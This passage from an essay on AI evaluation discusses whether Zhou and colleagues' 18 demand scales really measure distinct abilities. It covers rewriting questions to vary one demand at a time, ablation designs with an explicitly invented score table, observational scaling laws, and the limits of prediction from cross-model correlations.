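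Using only 19 numbers per question, the predictor averaged 0.84 when it had trained on questions from the same tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also uses the ratings to predict failures before a model answers.

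Accurate predictions are evidence that the scales measure difficulty, but not that each scale measures the ability it is named after. A rating for logical reasoning could predict failure because GPT-4o gives high ratings to questions that are hard for any reason. Zhou and colleagues say in the 2025 version that six of the 18 scales are enough for comparably good predictions, but in the final version they say that no subset comes close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. If six are enough, accurate prediction gives little reason to think that all 18 scales measure separate demands.

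### Changing one demand at a time

A more direct test is to rewrite a question so that only one of its demands changes. The n-back task already works this way, since the letters and instructions stay nearly the same while the number of steps back increases. Benchmark questions could be rewritten similarly. In the SimpleToM story about Mary and the mouldy crisps, for example, a writer could add that Mary has looked inside the can. The text and the questions would hardly change, but the model would no longer have to keep track of what Mary doesn't know.

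Existing pairs of benchmarks are rarely so well matched. OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics problems, has an easy and a hard part. The model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard one. According to Zhou and colleagues, the hard part demands more quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning, while its other demands are similar. These higher demands help explain the drop, but we can't tell from the two scores which of the three kinds of reasoning caused it.

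Making a task harder doesn't necessarily increase the intended demand either. Zhou and colleagues give the example of putting ten simple additions into one question that counts as correct only if every sum is right. A model that gets 95% of single additions right, with independent errors, would get about 60% (0.95^10) of these questions right. Its score would fall by 35 percentage points, although the additions would be no harder.

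Researchers could combine rewriting questions with disabling parameters. The invented scores below are for two versions of the same benchmark, before and after disabling a model's working memory.

| | Low memory demand | High memory demand |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 70% |
| Memory disabled | 76% | 50% |

Disabling memory lowers the score by 4 points on the low-demand version and 20 on the high-demand version. General damage would probably lower both scores by similar amounts, so the 16-point difference is evidence that the high-demand version draws on memory. To claim the same of the ordinary benchmark, the researcher would have to show that its questions make the same demand on memory. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind.

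### Prediction from correlated scores

Correlations across models can still be very useful to someone who only wants to know how a model will score. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of existing models instead of training new ones at a series of sizes. They summarised scores on standard benchmarks with a few principal components and assumed that each component rises with training compute in the same way within a family:

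component = a × log(compute) + b,

where a and b differ between families. A weighted sum of the components, passed through an S-shaped curve, then predicts the score on another task. They used this method to predict how larger models would do on tasks where small ones score near zero, and how GPT-4 would do as an agent, from simpler benchmarks.

The components don't need psychological names to be useful for prediction. Later work has mostly aimed at better or more efficient prediction. Examples include Kearns's statistical model, Zhu's comparison of one factor with three, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, which leaves its dimensions unnamed.

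Dhar and colleagues argue on principle for evaluating models without positing hidden abilities. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, which requires no assumption about intelligence. They add that an average isn't enough, because two models can have the same average when one fails only on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. Their definition can help a buyer choose a model for varied work, but it can't help a developer find out why a model fails.

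Zhou and colleagues object that factors computed across models depend on which models and benchmarks are included, so they soon become outdated. Prediction can also fail when someone changes a single model. In the invented example of memory and law, a straight line fitted to the four original models predicts 0.94 points more on law for each extra point on memory. The line would predict the law score of a fifth model well if that model followed the same pattern. But if a developer reversed the fine-tuning to raise one model's memory score by 6 points, the line would predict a gain of 5.6 points on law, when the model's law score would actually fall by 6.
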